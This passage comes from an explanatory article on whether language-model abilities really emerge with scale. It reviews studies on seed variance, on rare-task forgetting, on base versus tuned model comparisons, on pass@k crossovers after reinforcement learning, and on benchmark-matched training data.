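Some jumps may also survive a change of metric. Zhao and colleagues treat the roughly 8% of cases outside the two dominant BIG-bench metrics as abilities that stay emergent. That is generous, because other metrics can also have thresholds or other nonlinearities. Their own experiments are better evidence that some jumps survive.

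### The same recipe, trained hundreds of times

A scaling curve usually shows one training run per size, and Zhao and colleagues wanted to know how other runs would have turned out. Besides the counting networks described earlier, they trained small networks from scratch to add, with 200 seeds at each size. The addition networks learned from sums of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. Their task included markers for the digit positions and answers written in reverse, both of which earlier work had shown to help. The counting networks learned sequences of up to 30 numbers and had to continue to 60.

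At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that mostly failed on the longer problems and one that mostly succeeded, with few in between. Choosing one run per size could therefore produce almost any curve. In the counting task, the runs with seed 93 gave a sharp breakthrough and the runs with seed 205 gave a nearly straight line, although both sets used the same data and settings. (A seed has no lasting character across sizes. It produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different widths, so each curve is in effect a series of independent draws.)

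Suppose a successful training run always scores 0.90, a failed run always scores 0.02, and runs with larger models succeed more often.

| Model size | Chance of success | Mean score over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.90 |

The mean score rises steadily, while the most common score jumps between the third and fourth sizes. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern on an addition task, where the most common accuracy jumped at a certain width or depth, but the mean and the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose more smoothly.

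The one real break came between two layers and three, where successful runs appeared abruptly. Something similar happened between one attention head per layer and two (attention heads are the parts of a layer that look back at earlier tokens). In the counting task, no single-layer network, however wide, managed the longer sequences, though all of them were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a task can have a true minimum network size, but one well below the size at which most runs succeed. Someone who does only one run per size would probably put the minimum too high.

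They also checked whether exact-match scoring had created the two clusters. For each sum, they took the loss on the worst-predicted token of the answer, then averaged this over all the sums. This score is continuous, with no pass mark, and the runs still clustered. So the metric explanation is incomplete, at least for these tasks. A continuous score can still change steeply, but every run is scored the same way, so the metric can't explain why two networks with the same design and training data end up so far apart.

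### Reinitialised copies of Qwen2.5

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead started from the base models of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They randomized the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer, then retrained the whole network. Each training mixture combined news text with practice questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The main text says they made 80 such copies for each mixture, but an appendix gives 20 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model's results across mixtures.

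When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most copies of the smaller model scored close to 0%, because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into one cluster near zero and another at or above the guessing level of 25%. Above 20%, all 80 copies were around the guessing level or better. The larger model had no cluster near zero at 10%, so it needed fewer examples than the smaller model to avoid these failures.

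The clusters also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers. For the smaller model at the 10% mixture, Zhao and colleagues applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest distribution with a single peak. The p-value was below 0.001, so a single-peaked distribution would very rarely produce such a large departure. But the copies' ordinary training loss formed one smooth peak, so a developer watching only that loss would not have known which copies could answer the questions.

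These results are weaker evidence about pretraining than the number of copies suggests. Each copy kept nearly everything the original model had learned, so the experiment measures variation in relearning a skill rather than in learning it from scratch. The copies also divide mainly by whether they can produce a valid answer letter, which has little to do with knowledge of the 57 subjects. The experiment covers only two model sizes, which is too few for a scaling curve.

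A third experiment avoids the first of these problems, because Zhao and colleagues trained the networks from scratch, with 80 seeds per setting. The networks had to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the right question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A network that moves the first auxiliary verb instead produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training questions fitted both this rule and the correct one, but the test sentences fitted only the correct one.

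Networks with three layers formed a single cluster around 70% accuracy and applied neither rule consistently. Networks with six layers were more consistent but not always more correct, since most got everything right but some got everything wrong.

Averaging over seeds doesn't remove every jump. In this experiment, mean accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80% when Zhao and colleagues raised the share of sentences that favour the correct rule to 10%. However, they were varying the make-up of the data, not model size.

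### Fifty runs of Pythia

Full pretraining runs look much more stable. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the Pythia family to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The resulting fifty runs, 45 of them new, each have 154 checkpoints. The seed affected both the starting weights and how the training text was shuffled and grouped.

For a given size, accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds. At every size, scores also consistently began to rise above chance at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Scores on gender bias tests varied much more, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute to unreliable tests rather than real differences between the models.

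Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs were exceptions. Their training loss spiked and their scores dropped suddenly. If a developer had trained that size only once, it might have released one of these models, and the family's scaling curve would then have bent at its largest model for reasons unrelated to size. Ten runs are too few to show how common such failures are, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to over 50%.

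Runs with similar total scores also gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured the agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa settled at about 0.5, which means that two runs choose the same option about 62% of the time on a four-option test with evenly spread answers. An average over hundreds of questions is therefore much more stable than a score on a small group of them, such as those that need one particular skill.

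The results of PolyPythias and the experiments by Zhao and colleagues are compatible, because they mostly measure different things. Stable averages on easy tests are weak evidence about an ability that models can barely learn. On the harder tests, including ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande, every Pythia model scored at chance, so there was no onset to compare across seeds. When other researchers followed specific capabilities using ten seeds per Pythia size, as described earlier, they found that onsets differed between seeds.

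Much larger models could behave differently. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten 7-billion-parameter models trained with different seeds, but their creators had not released the checkpoints.

### Why small models keep forgetting rare tasks

If chance decides whether a model of a given size learns a task, something must still make larger models more likely to learn it. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes that small models learn from rare examples but forget what they learned from one before they see the next.

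They begin with a standard formula for the average loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

loss = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants. More data shrinks only the last term. The middle term depends on the number of parameters, and with α at about 0.46, making a model ten times larger reduces this term to about 35% of its former value. A small model therefore keeps some loss above L₀ that no amount of data will remove. Huang and colleagues don't treat this as a proof, since the formula may not hold for unlimited data. The formula also doesn't show which tasks the small model fails to learn.

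To find out, Huang and colleagues studied simple networks that had to learn 32 regression tasks at once, some common and some rare. Each task has several features. A feature's value to the network is how much it reduces the task's error, multiplied by how often the task occurs. They prove that the best network of width N keeps only the N most valuable features.

Suppose a common task makes up 90% of the data and a rare one 10%, and each has three features of importance 1, 0.5 and 0.2. Weighted by frequency, the common task's features have importance 0.9, 0.45 and 0.18, while the rare task's best feature has only 0.1. A network with room for three features therefore learns only the common task's. The same network could have learned the rare task perfectly if trained on it alone, so it fails because the tasks compete for room, not because it can't represent the answer.

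A real jump can coexist with smoothly falling loss. In the simplest case, each task needs just one feature, and a network of width N learns the N most common tasks. Huang and colleagues trained networks at 17 widths and found almost exactly this pattern. Each task goes from unlearned to learned at its own width, but the total loss falls gradually because any one rare task contributes little to it.

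The network forgets the rare task because a rare example pushes the weights towards that task and the common examples that follow push them back. In a version with a single neuron, the trace of the rare task shrinks exponentially with the number of common updates between rare examples. A larger network can learn the common tasks well enough that they produce only weak updates, so the trace survives until the next rare example, which adds to it.

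To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for a fixed number of steps and then supplied the missing examples all at once, so that the total stayed the same. Longer gaps hurt performance in every network, but far more in narrow ones. That result is hard to explain if only the number of examples matters.

They then moved to language models, training OLMo models with nominal sizes of 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. They added examples of two tasks that were unlikely to appear in the ordinary training text. Both tasks used 100 random words or word parts, each secretly assigned a number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these items are followed by a label for whether the first has the smaller number. For example, "pony" is the label for true, so "address analyze pony" means that "address" has a smaller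 number than "analyze". In the other task, two items are followed by the item whose number is the sum of theirs, with any hundreds dropped.

The planted examples appeared at rates ranging from about 1,000 per training batch to one every ten batches. Huang and colleagues kept half of each task's 10,000 possible examples for testing, so a model could not pass by memorising.

The larger models learned the tasks at frequencies where the smaller ones failed, and applied the rules to unseen examples. On the addition task, only larger models that frequently saw the task went from memorising examples to solving new ones. As expected, the gap experiment again showed that longer gaps between planted examples led to a higher loss on the task when the total number of examples was held constant.

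All-or-nothing scoring of long answers can't have produced these differences, because each answer is a single token and the training loss follows the same pattern. Huang and colleagues also measured how similar the updates from ordinary text were to the direction that would improve the comparison task, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. In the 20-million-parameter model, the similarity averaged 0.10 and varied widely, by about 0.09, so ordinary text kept disturbing the neurons the task needed. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the similarity was almost exactly zero.

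This is the best evidence of the three for a change in the model itself, but it doesn't show how sharp the change is. The model called 20M has 29 million parameters and the one called 300M has 371 million, and the change could be abrupt or gradual within that thirteenfold gap. Huang and colleagues also say they did not test larger models, or models trained on far more data than usual for their size. They present forgetting as one cause among several, since larger models may also represent more and learn faster from each example. According to The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones*, an MIT team has instead linked scaling to the geometry of how models store more concepts than they have dimensions.

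If Huang and colleagues are right, the size at which an ability appears depends on how often examples of it occur in the training text. A developer could then move the onset to a smaller model by adding examples, which Huang and colleagues suggest may be more efficient than building a larger model. Two families with the same sizes but different training text should also have different onsets. The gaps between rare examples depend on the order of the data, which the random seed controls. This may be one reason training runs of same-sized models diverge, although Huang and colleagues did not test it.

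### When each size was trained once

The invented family above shows how little a single run per size can reveal about an ability near its threshold. If each size's result is drawn independently with the success chances in the table, there is a 58% chance that the released family shows one clean jump from failure to success, which could come at any size from the second to the fifth. There is a 39% chance that some model fails where a smaller one succeeded, which would look like inverse scaling.

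Comparing families is even harder. Suppose two developers used the same recipe, with the same chance of success at each model size, and trained each size once. The smallest successful model would still differ in size between the two families about 77% of the time. A researcher could easily attribute this to the architecture or the training data, even though both were the same.

These figures assume the worst case, in which every run either succeeds or fails outright. PolyPythias suggests that broad averages on familiar tests are much more reliable, so a single run per model size is reasonable evidence for them. A single run is most likely to mislead for narrow skills and for scores that are at chance in one model and far above it in the next.

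Researchers can at least check whether the metric is causing the jump without training a model. They can rescore the same outputs with partial credit, use token probabilities where the developer provides them, and add enough questions to distinguish low accuracy from zero. If the jump disappears, they don't need to look for a cause in the network.

If the jump remains, only more training runs, and quite a few of them, can separate the effect of size from luck. At a size where one run in five succeeds, five runs will all fail 33% of the time and ten will all fail 11% of the time. Testing several late checkpoints of one run doesn't solve this, because they share the same starting weights and data order. Repeating the smaller sizes is often affordable, and it can show that an ability thought to be missing there appears in some runs. Nobody outside the developer can usually repeat a run at the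 largest sizes, so the results support a claim about the released model but not about every model of its size.

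## How do base, instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained versions differ on the same probes?

Developers often release each size of a model as a base model and one or more tuned versions. The scaling curve can look quite different between these versions, and a jump that appears only in the tuned versions needs a different explanation from one that also appears in the base models.

### Every size at every tuning stage

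In a crossed design, researchers give the same probe to every size at every tuning stage. Here are some hypothetical scores, in percent:

| | Small model | Large model | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Tuned | 15 | 60 | 45 |
| Gain from tuning | 5 | 40 | |

Tuning adds 5 points to the small model's score and 40 to the large model's. Statisticians call the 35-point difference between those gains an interaction, because the effect of tuning depends on size. Measuring it takes all four scores. Someone who tests only the tuned models sees a rise from 15 to 60 and may conclude that the ability emerged with size, while the base models alone show a modest rise from 10 to 20. Comparing the small base model with the large tuned one gives a 50-point difference, but doesn't show how much of it comes from size and how much from tuning.

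An interaction can also be an artefact of the metric. Suppose tuning multiplies the odds of a right answer (right answers per wrong one) by four at every model size. A small model then goes from 2% to 7.5%, and a large one from 50% to 80%. The gains are 5.5 and 30 percentage points, although the odds changed by the same factor. In the table above, tuning multiplies the odds by 1.6 for the small model and by 6 for the large one, so the interaction appears in odds as well as in percentage points.

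*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) compares four sizes of Qwen2.5 with versions trained using SimpleRL-Zoo, a public recipe for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. All the models attempted the same 1,000 problems.

| Parameters | Gain in accuracy from reinforcement learning (points) | Base responses cut off at the length limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
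| 1.5 billion | 26.2 | 78.4 |
| 7 billion | 14.5 | 1.9 |
| 14 billion | 14.3 | 1.4 |
| 32 billion | 14.8 | 1.1 |

Reinforcement learning gives nearly the same gain from 7 to 32 billion parameters, so it raises scores without making them increase faster with model size. The smallest model gains much more, but much of the extra gain may come from learning to stop before the limit of about 8,000 tokens. Its base version usually kept writing until it reached that limit, and a response cut off before its final answer counted as wrong.

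### Why base and chat models can't simply share a prompt

A base model given a bare question may answer it, add similar questions, or answer and keep writing. Developers tune chat models on conversations with special markers between turns, and these models work best when the markers are present. Any single prompt therefore resembles one version's training data more than the other's.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave the base and tuned models the same prompt, usually the one used in reinforcement learning, with no solved examples. They left out examples because these might improve the base model's reasoning as well as its formatting. Without them, the base models often produced unformatted or nonsensical responses, whereas the tuned models had usually been trained with that prompt. The difference in single-attempt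 accuracy therefore reflects formatting as well as mathematical ability.

Researchers can give each version the prompt format that suits it, with solved examples for the base model and conversation markers for the chat model. But the prompt then changes along with the model, so a difference in results could come from either. Researchers can also compare the probabilities that the models assign to the answer options, so that no model has to format its answer or stop at the right point. However, this prevents a reasoning model from writing out its working, as it was trained to do.

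I most trust comparisons that test both the base and tuned versions with a bare question and with solved examples, and report all four scores. If tuning appears to add 40 points with a bare question but only 5 once the base model has seen solved examples, the tuning has mostly taught the model how to respond.

Using the same sampling settings for every version can also favour one over another. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and Yue and colleagues found that the base model got worse above a temperature of 1.0 while the tuned model stayed fairly stable. They used 0.6, where both did well.

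### Are emergent abilities just in-context learning?

Solved examples show a model the format, but the model can also learn a new task from them without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and Lu and colleagues (2024) argued that it accounts for most apparent emergent abilities. Berti and colleagues describe Lu's experiments, which covered 22 tasks and four older model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon). Without solved examples, the models barely beat chance on 20 of the tasks. The two exceptions were a test of Hindu knowledge, which relies on memory, and a test of grammar with nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning improves general performance but doesn't produce genuine reasoning.

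Berti and colleagues reply that later models have made this conclusion doubtful. They cite Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 96.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and OpenAI o3's score of 87.7% on graduate-level science questions. These scores show that tuned models can now solve hard problems, but not which stage of training made the difference, because outsiders can't test those models' base versions under the same conditions.

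If a large model can add after seeing solved examples and a small one can't, the large model has an ability the small one lacks. Calling that ability in-context learning doesn't explain why only the large model can learn from the examples. The experiments by Lu and colleagues are therefore stronger evidence that scores depend on the prompt than that nothing emerged.

### Forecasting emergence by finetuning small models

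Tuning on one particular task can be useful even to someone who only cares about untuned models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues used it to forecast when larger models would begin to beat chance. They measured scale by pretraining loss, so a lower number means a stronger model, and described performance with a flat line followed by a rising one:

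performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score at chance, and A is the slope once improvement begins. E is the loss at which improvement begins, called the point of emergence.

They then finetuned the models on examples of the task and found that E moved towards weaker models, and moved further with more examples. Suppose chance is 25%, A is 100, and finetuning moves E from 2.0 to 2.2.

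| Pretraining loss | Score before finetuning | Score after finetuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| 1.9 | 35 | 55 | 20 |

Finetuning has only shifted the whole curve sideways, yet the gain from tuning grows with the strength of the model. An interaction between tuning and model strength in a crossed design can therefore mean that tuning made the ability appear earlier, rather than that large models respond to tuning in a special way.

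To make a forecast, Snell and colleagues fitted a formula for how the point of emergence depends on D, the number of finetuning examples:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

The constants k, α and C come from the data. The method has four steps:

1. Take checkpoints of a small model that still score at about chance with ordinary prompting.
2. Finetune each checkpoint on several different amounts of task data.
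3. Fit both formulas together to all the resulting scores.
4. Set D to the number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt, and read off the loss at which an untuned model should start to improve.

Snell and colleagues made the forecast from checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The four tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true point. A nat is a unit of loss, and 0.1 nats corresponds to a difference of about 10% in the typical probability a model gives the correct next token.

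The forecasts succeeded on all four tasks when they used all the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints. Snell and colleagues then removed the strongest checkpoints to see how early they could have made the forecasts. On MMLU, they could forecast emergence from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model past the point of emergence. The figure was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. Forecasts from still weaker checkpoints failed, some badly.

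The GSM8K figure is a little high because it is based on the earliest success and ignores a narrow failure between that success and the next. A factor of four is also not much warning when developers increase compute quickly. Snell and colleagues compare this factor with the thousandfold extrapolation OpenAI reported for tasks on which models had already begun to improve.

They also tried the method on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved only 0.16% of problems. They forecast that a Llama 2 model would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no model that large to test the forecast.

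These results don't show whether finetuning creates an ability or elicits it. Each forecast used checkpoints finetuned on widely varying amounts of data, but some of the most informative scores came from those finetuned on the least, often a few hundred examples. That seems too few to teach school mathematics from scratch, which suggests elicitation. But Snell and colleagues leave the question open. Finetuning may instead speed up a change that further pretraining would have produced anyway.

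### What pass@k measures

For reasoning models, the dispute over creating or eliciting has centred on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero.

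| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The tuned model scores far higher than the base model when each gets one attempt, but lower when each gets ten, because the base model occasionally solves the second problem and the tuned model never does. Researchers call this reversal a crossover.

In practice nobody knows p, so researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k answers contain at least one correct answer. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

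The choice of k can also change when an ability appears to emerge. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average looks incapable at k = 1, but has a 63% chance of solving it at least once at k = 1,000. Anyone who says an ability emerged during reasoning training should therefore state how many attempts the base model got.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Yue and colleagues started the dispute in April 2025 by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and problems with images. The tuned models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models usually caught up and overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already reach, but doesn't add new ones.

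In one experiment, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model was trained on 2,000 competition problems and tested on 821 others. All scores are percentages.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, other problems | pass@256, other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Nearly all the improvement on problems outside the training set comes in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 barely falls. After that, the model gains another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the others, and its pass@256 drops by more than 4 points. So training for too long on too few problems may partly explain the loss of coverage.

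Some results in the same paper fit its conclusion less well. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and the models trained with three of them scored slightly above the base model's pass@256 on the 821 problems. On MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, all six scored above the base model. The margins are tiny, but the results don't show a consistent loss relative to the base model.

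A more direct test compares which problems each model solves. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, the base model solved 23 and the tuned version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On a sample of coding problems, the tuned model solved 20, including one that its starting model did not. That starting model was instruction-tuned, as is common in work on code, so the coding result doesn't compare a model trained with reinforcement learning to a true base model.

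Yue and colleagues found a different pattern for distillation, in which a model trains on worked solutions written by a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. People call both distilled models and models trained with reinforcement learning "reasoning models", so a researcher can't tell from the label alone which kind of training produced a gain.

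### Lucky guesses

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) objects that, on problems with numerical answers, a model given many attempts can succeed by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. The paper proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the attempts succeed. In the two-problem example, the tuned model covers one problem at thresholds of both 50% and 1%, while the base model covers neither at 50% and both at 1%. Plotting every threshold would show that the tuned model solves one problem more reliably but no longer solves the other.

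*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as correct only if both the working and the answer are right. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this stricter scoring removed the crossover on AIME 2024 and 2025, and the tuned version stayed ahead up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems came out after the base model's training cutoff, so it can't have memorised them. However, another language model, with only 8 billion parameters, graded the working, and its grades may have been biased towards the tidier style of a tuned model.

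Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection that correct answers might be lucky guesses. They read the working for the hardest AIME problems that each model solved, and found at least one sound solution for 5 of 6 problems from the base model (leaving out an ambiguous case) and 4 of 6 from the tuned model. These samples are far too small to settle the question. Their coding results are stronger evidence against guessing, because a program has to pass a series of tests and random code almost never does.

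### Are the crossovers real?

In September 2026, Yang asked whether the published crossovers are larger than chance would produce. Pass@k values at neighbouring k come from the same answers, so if one is too high by luck, the next will be too. Two curves can cross on a graph for this reason alone. Yang required statistical evidence that the tuned model was ahead at some smaller k and behind at some larger one, using error ranges that held for the whole curve at once.

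Among nine public models tested at their usual length limits, only one showed a crossover that met this standard. It did so narrowly, and the result was no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models. But many of the tests had low statistical power. For one model, Yang estimated that 1,000 problems gave only a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the expected size, so the lack of a significant result for that model is very weak evidence against a loss.

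The limit on answer length also affected whether the curves crossed. Yang gave the same 1,000 problems to DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and to the model it was trained from. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer, the curves did not cross. At 16,000 they crossed, but the evidence was too weak to meet the standard. At 32,000 it met the standard. The starting model wrote longer answers, so the shortest limit cut off 31% of them, compared with 12% of DeepScaleR's, and the starting model failed some problems it could have solved with more tokens.

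With 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new problems, DeepScaleR and another 1.5-billion-parameter model crossed below their shared starting model, while two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss. All four models came from different training projects, so this difference could reflect training recipe, size or both.

Yang also looked at where the losses came from. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the second 1.5-billion-parameter model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Across the model pairs, success rates on hard problems rose on average, and the late losses came from the 2 to 3% of previously solvable problems whose success rate fell to zero. On those problems, the trained models kept giving the same wrong answer, and in most cases they still failed when Yang supplied the opening of a correct solution.

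This is the most convincing account so far, because it explains both the gain and the loss. It is also consistent with what Yue and colleagues report about the training's effect on some problems. Yang ran a controlled comparison of models trained from one 1.5-billion-parameter base model. All four reinforcement learning runs fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096, while a version trained on worked solutions stayed ahead of it throughout.

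### A proof that gains have a price

In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) claims to settle the dispute with a theorem. Liu treats a model as using a fixed set of strategies, and reinforcement learning as changing how often it uses each one. Suppose 70% of the problems on a test can be solved only with algebra and the other 30% only with geometry, and the model uses each strategy half the time. If training raises its use of algebra to 90%, pass@1 rises from 50% to 66%. But single-attempt success on the geometry problems falls from 50% to 10%, and pass@10 over the whole test falls from 99.9% to about 90%.

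Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that works on some problems, any gain in pass@1 must make some problem harder for the model. The proof doesn't apply when one strategy is at least as good as all the others on every problem, since the model can then use that strategy more.

The proof shows how a crossover can arise, but it can't show that reinforcement learning never adds an ability. It assumes that the strategies and their success rates stay fixed, so a model in this framework can't discover a new method or get better at an old one. Liu's conclusion that reinforcement learning cannot widen what a model can solve follows largely from that assumption.

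### Qwen, Llama and the training data

The same reinforcement learning recipe can also affect model families differently. In Yang's comparison, the SimpleRL-Zoo versions of the three larger Qwen2.5 models fell behind their base models at 25 to 34 attempts, while the Llama-3.1-8B version fell behind at 74. Allowing for error, Yang could conclude that the tuned version was ahead through 12 attempts for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and through 29 for Llama.

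This is thin evidence for a family difference, because there is only one Llama model and its crossover was not statistically supported. Llama was also weaker at mathematics to begin with, so on one set of olympiad problems Yue and colleagues drew 1,024 answers per problem from Llama and 128 from Qwen. A weaker base model needs more attempts to catch up, whatever its architecture. A fairer test would compare Qwen and Llama models whose base versions score about the same.

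Pretraining data may explain part of such a difference. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports experiments that used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models on one kind of task, then tested them on others. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose even after training on other kinds of task, while scores on logic puzzles, simulation and tables rose mainly after training on those tasks. The paper suggests this is because Qwen2.5 had seen much more mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out those skills.

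If training on unrelated tasks raises a model's score on a probe, the training probably elicited an ability the model already had. If only training on the probed task raises the score, that training may have taught the model something new.

The paper also released two models called GURU, trained on a mixture of all these tasks, and compared them with models from other projects that had concentrated on mathematics. Every model started from Qwen2.5. Their scores on Zebra Puzzle, a test of logical deduction, differ enormously:

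| Training | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GURU | 39.4 | 45.2 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Here the training mixture matters far more than size. A researcher who compared GURU with a Llama model trained only on mathematics could easily mistake the effect of the mixture for a difference between model families.

GURU's results on AIME look more like an effect of size. The 7-billion-parameter version fell below its base model at 64 attempts, and the 32-billion-parameter version never did. But Yue and colleagues found that a model trained from the same 32-billion-parameter base with a different reinforcement learning recipe did fall below it on AIME 2024. So the larger size doesn't prevent this by itself.

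### What a clean comparison looks like

Pooling large numbers of models doesn't remove these problems. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) studied thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found a clear gap between base and tuned models, but no significant difference between models tuned with ordinary finetuning, instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Each group mixed models with different developers, sizes and training data, so real differences between the tuning methods could have cancelled out.

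A better comparison follows one set of weights through its training stages. The Allen Institute for AI made this possible with OLMo 3 by publishing intermediate checkpoints as well as the finished models. For the reasoning versions, a researcher can test the base model, then the same model after training on example responses, after preference tuning and after reinforcement learning. Any difference between two neighbouring checkpoints then comes from the one training stage between them. The training data is also public, so the researcher can search it for material that resembles the probe.

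The order of the training stages still matters. A gain from the last stage is the effect of reinforcement learning on a model that has already had two kinds of tuning, and the same training applied directly to the base model might have a larger or smaller effect. The step from the base model to the first tuned checkpoint remains the hardest to interpret because the prompt also has to change, whereas the later checkpoints can all receive the same conversation format.

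OLMo 3's reasoning models come in two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Testing both would fill in a table like the one at the start of this section and show whether a training stage adds more to the larger model, but two sizes are too few to show whether any extra gain appears suddenly or gradually between them.

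## What goes wrong when models from different labs are compared?

Qwen and Llama models differ in their training text, tokenizers and tuning, and each difference can make an ability seem to appear in one family and not in the other. The Allen Institute publishes enough about OLMo 3 for outsiders to follow one model from stage to stage, but no such series of stages connects a Qwen model to a Llama model.

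### Training on the test task

A developer can prepare a model for a test without showing it the test's questions, by training it on material that resembles the test's task or format. This is called test-task training. The developer might add question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining text, or try several text mixtures and keep the one that gives the best benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes using a small classifier to find documents that resemble benchmark examples, then keeping the top tenth of the text. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that training on text filtered to match the wording of tests gave higher scores than training on randomly chosen text, even with every overlapping test item removed.

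In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) ran the strongest experiment on how such training affects comparisons. They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, 34 from before November 2023 and 22 from then on. They chose that cutoff because developers' reports begin to mention training on test tasks in late 2023. Moving it to September 2023 or January 2024 made little difference to the results.

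Newer models might score higher simply because they used more compute, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted a formula that allows for it:

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N + r

C is pretraining compute, r is the score at chance, c is the point on the log scale where accuracy starts to rise, and α is the slope after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of a newer model over an older one with the same compute.

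They then finetuned every model on the same task data and tested it again. They used about 100,000 questions from other tests for multiple choice and about 600,000 problems for mathematics. The last column gives the size of the remaining gap, whichever group was ahead.

| Test | Newer models' lead (points) | Gap after equal finetuning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
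| ARC-Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the remaining gaps is statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the finetuning, as expected if the newer ones had already had similar training.

The last two rows help to rule out memorised questions as the explanation. ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (everyday situations) normally use a "cloze" format, which takes the option with the highest probability as a continuation as the model's answer. Newer models had no significant lead in that format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options as A to D and asked for a letter, newer models led by 11 to 12 points on the same questions. Memorised questions should have helped in both formats. Switching MMLU from letters to cloze cut the newer models' lead to less than one point.

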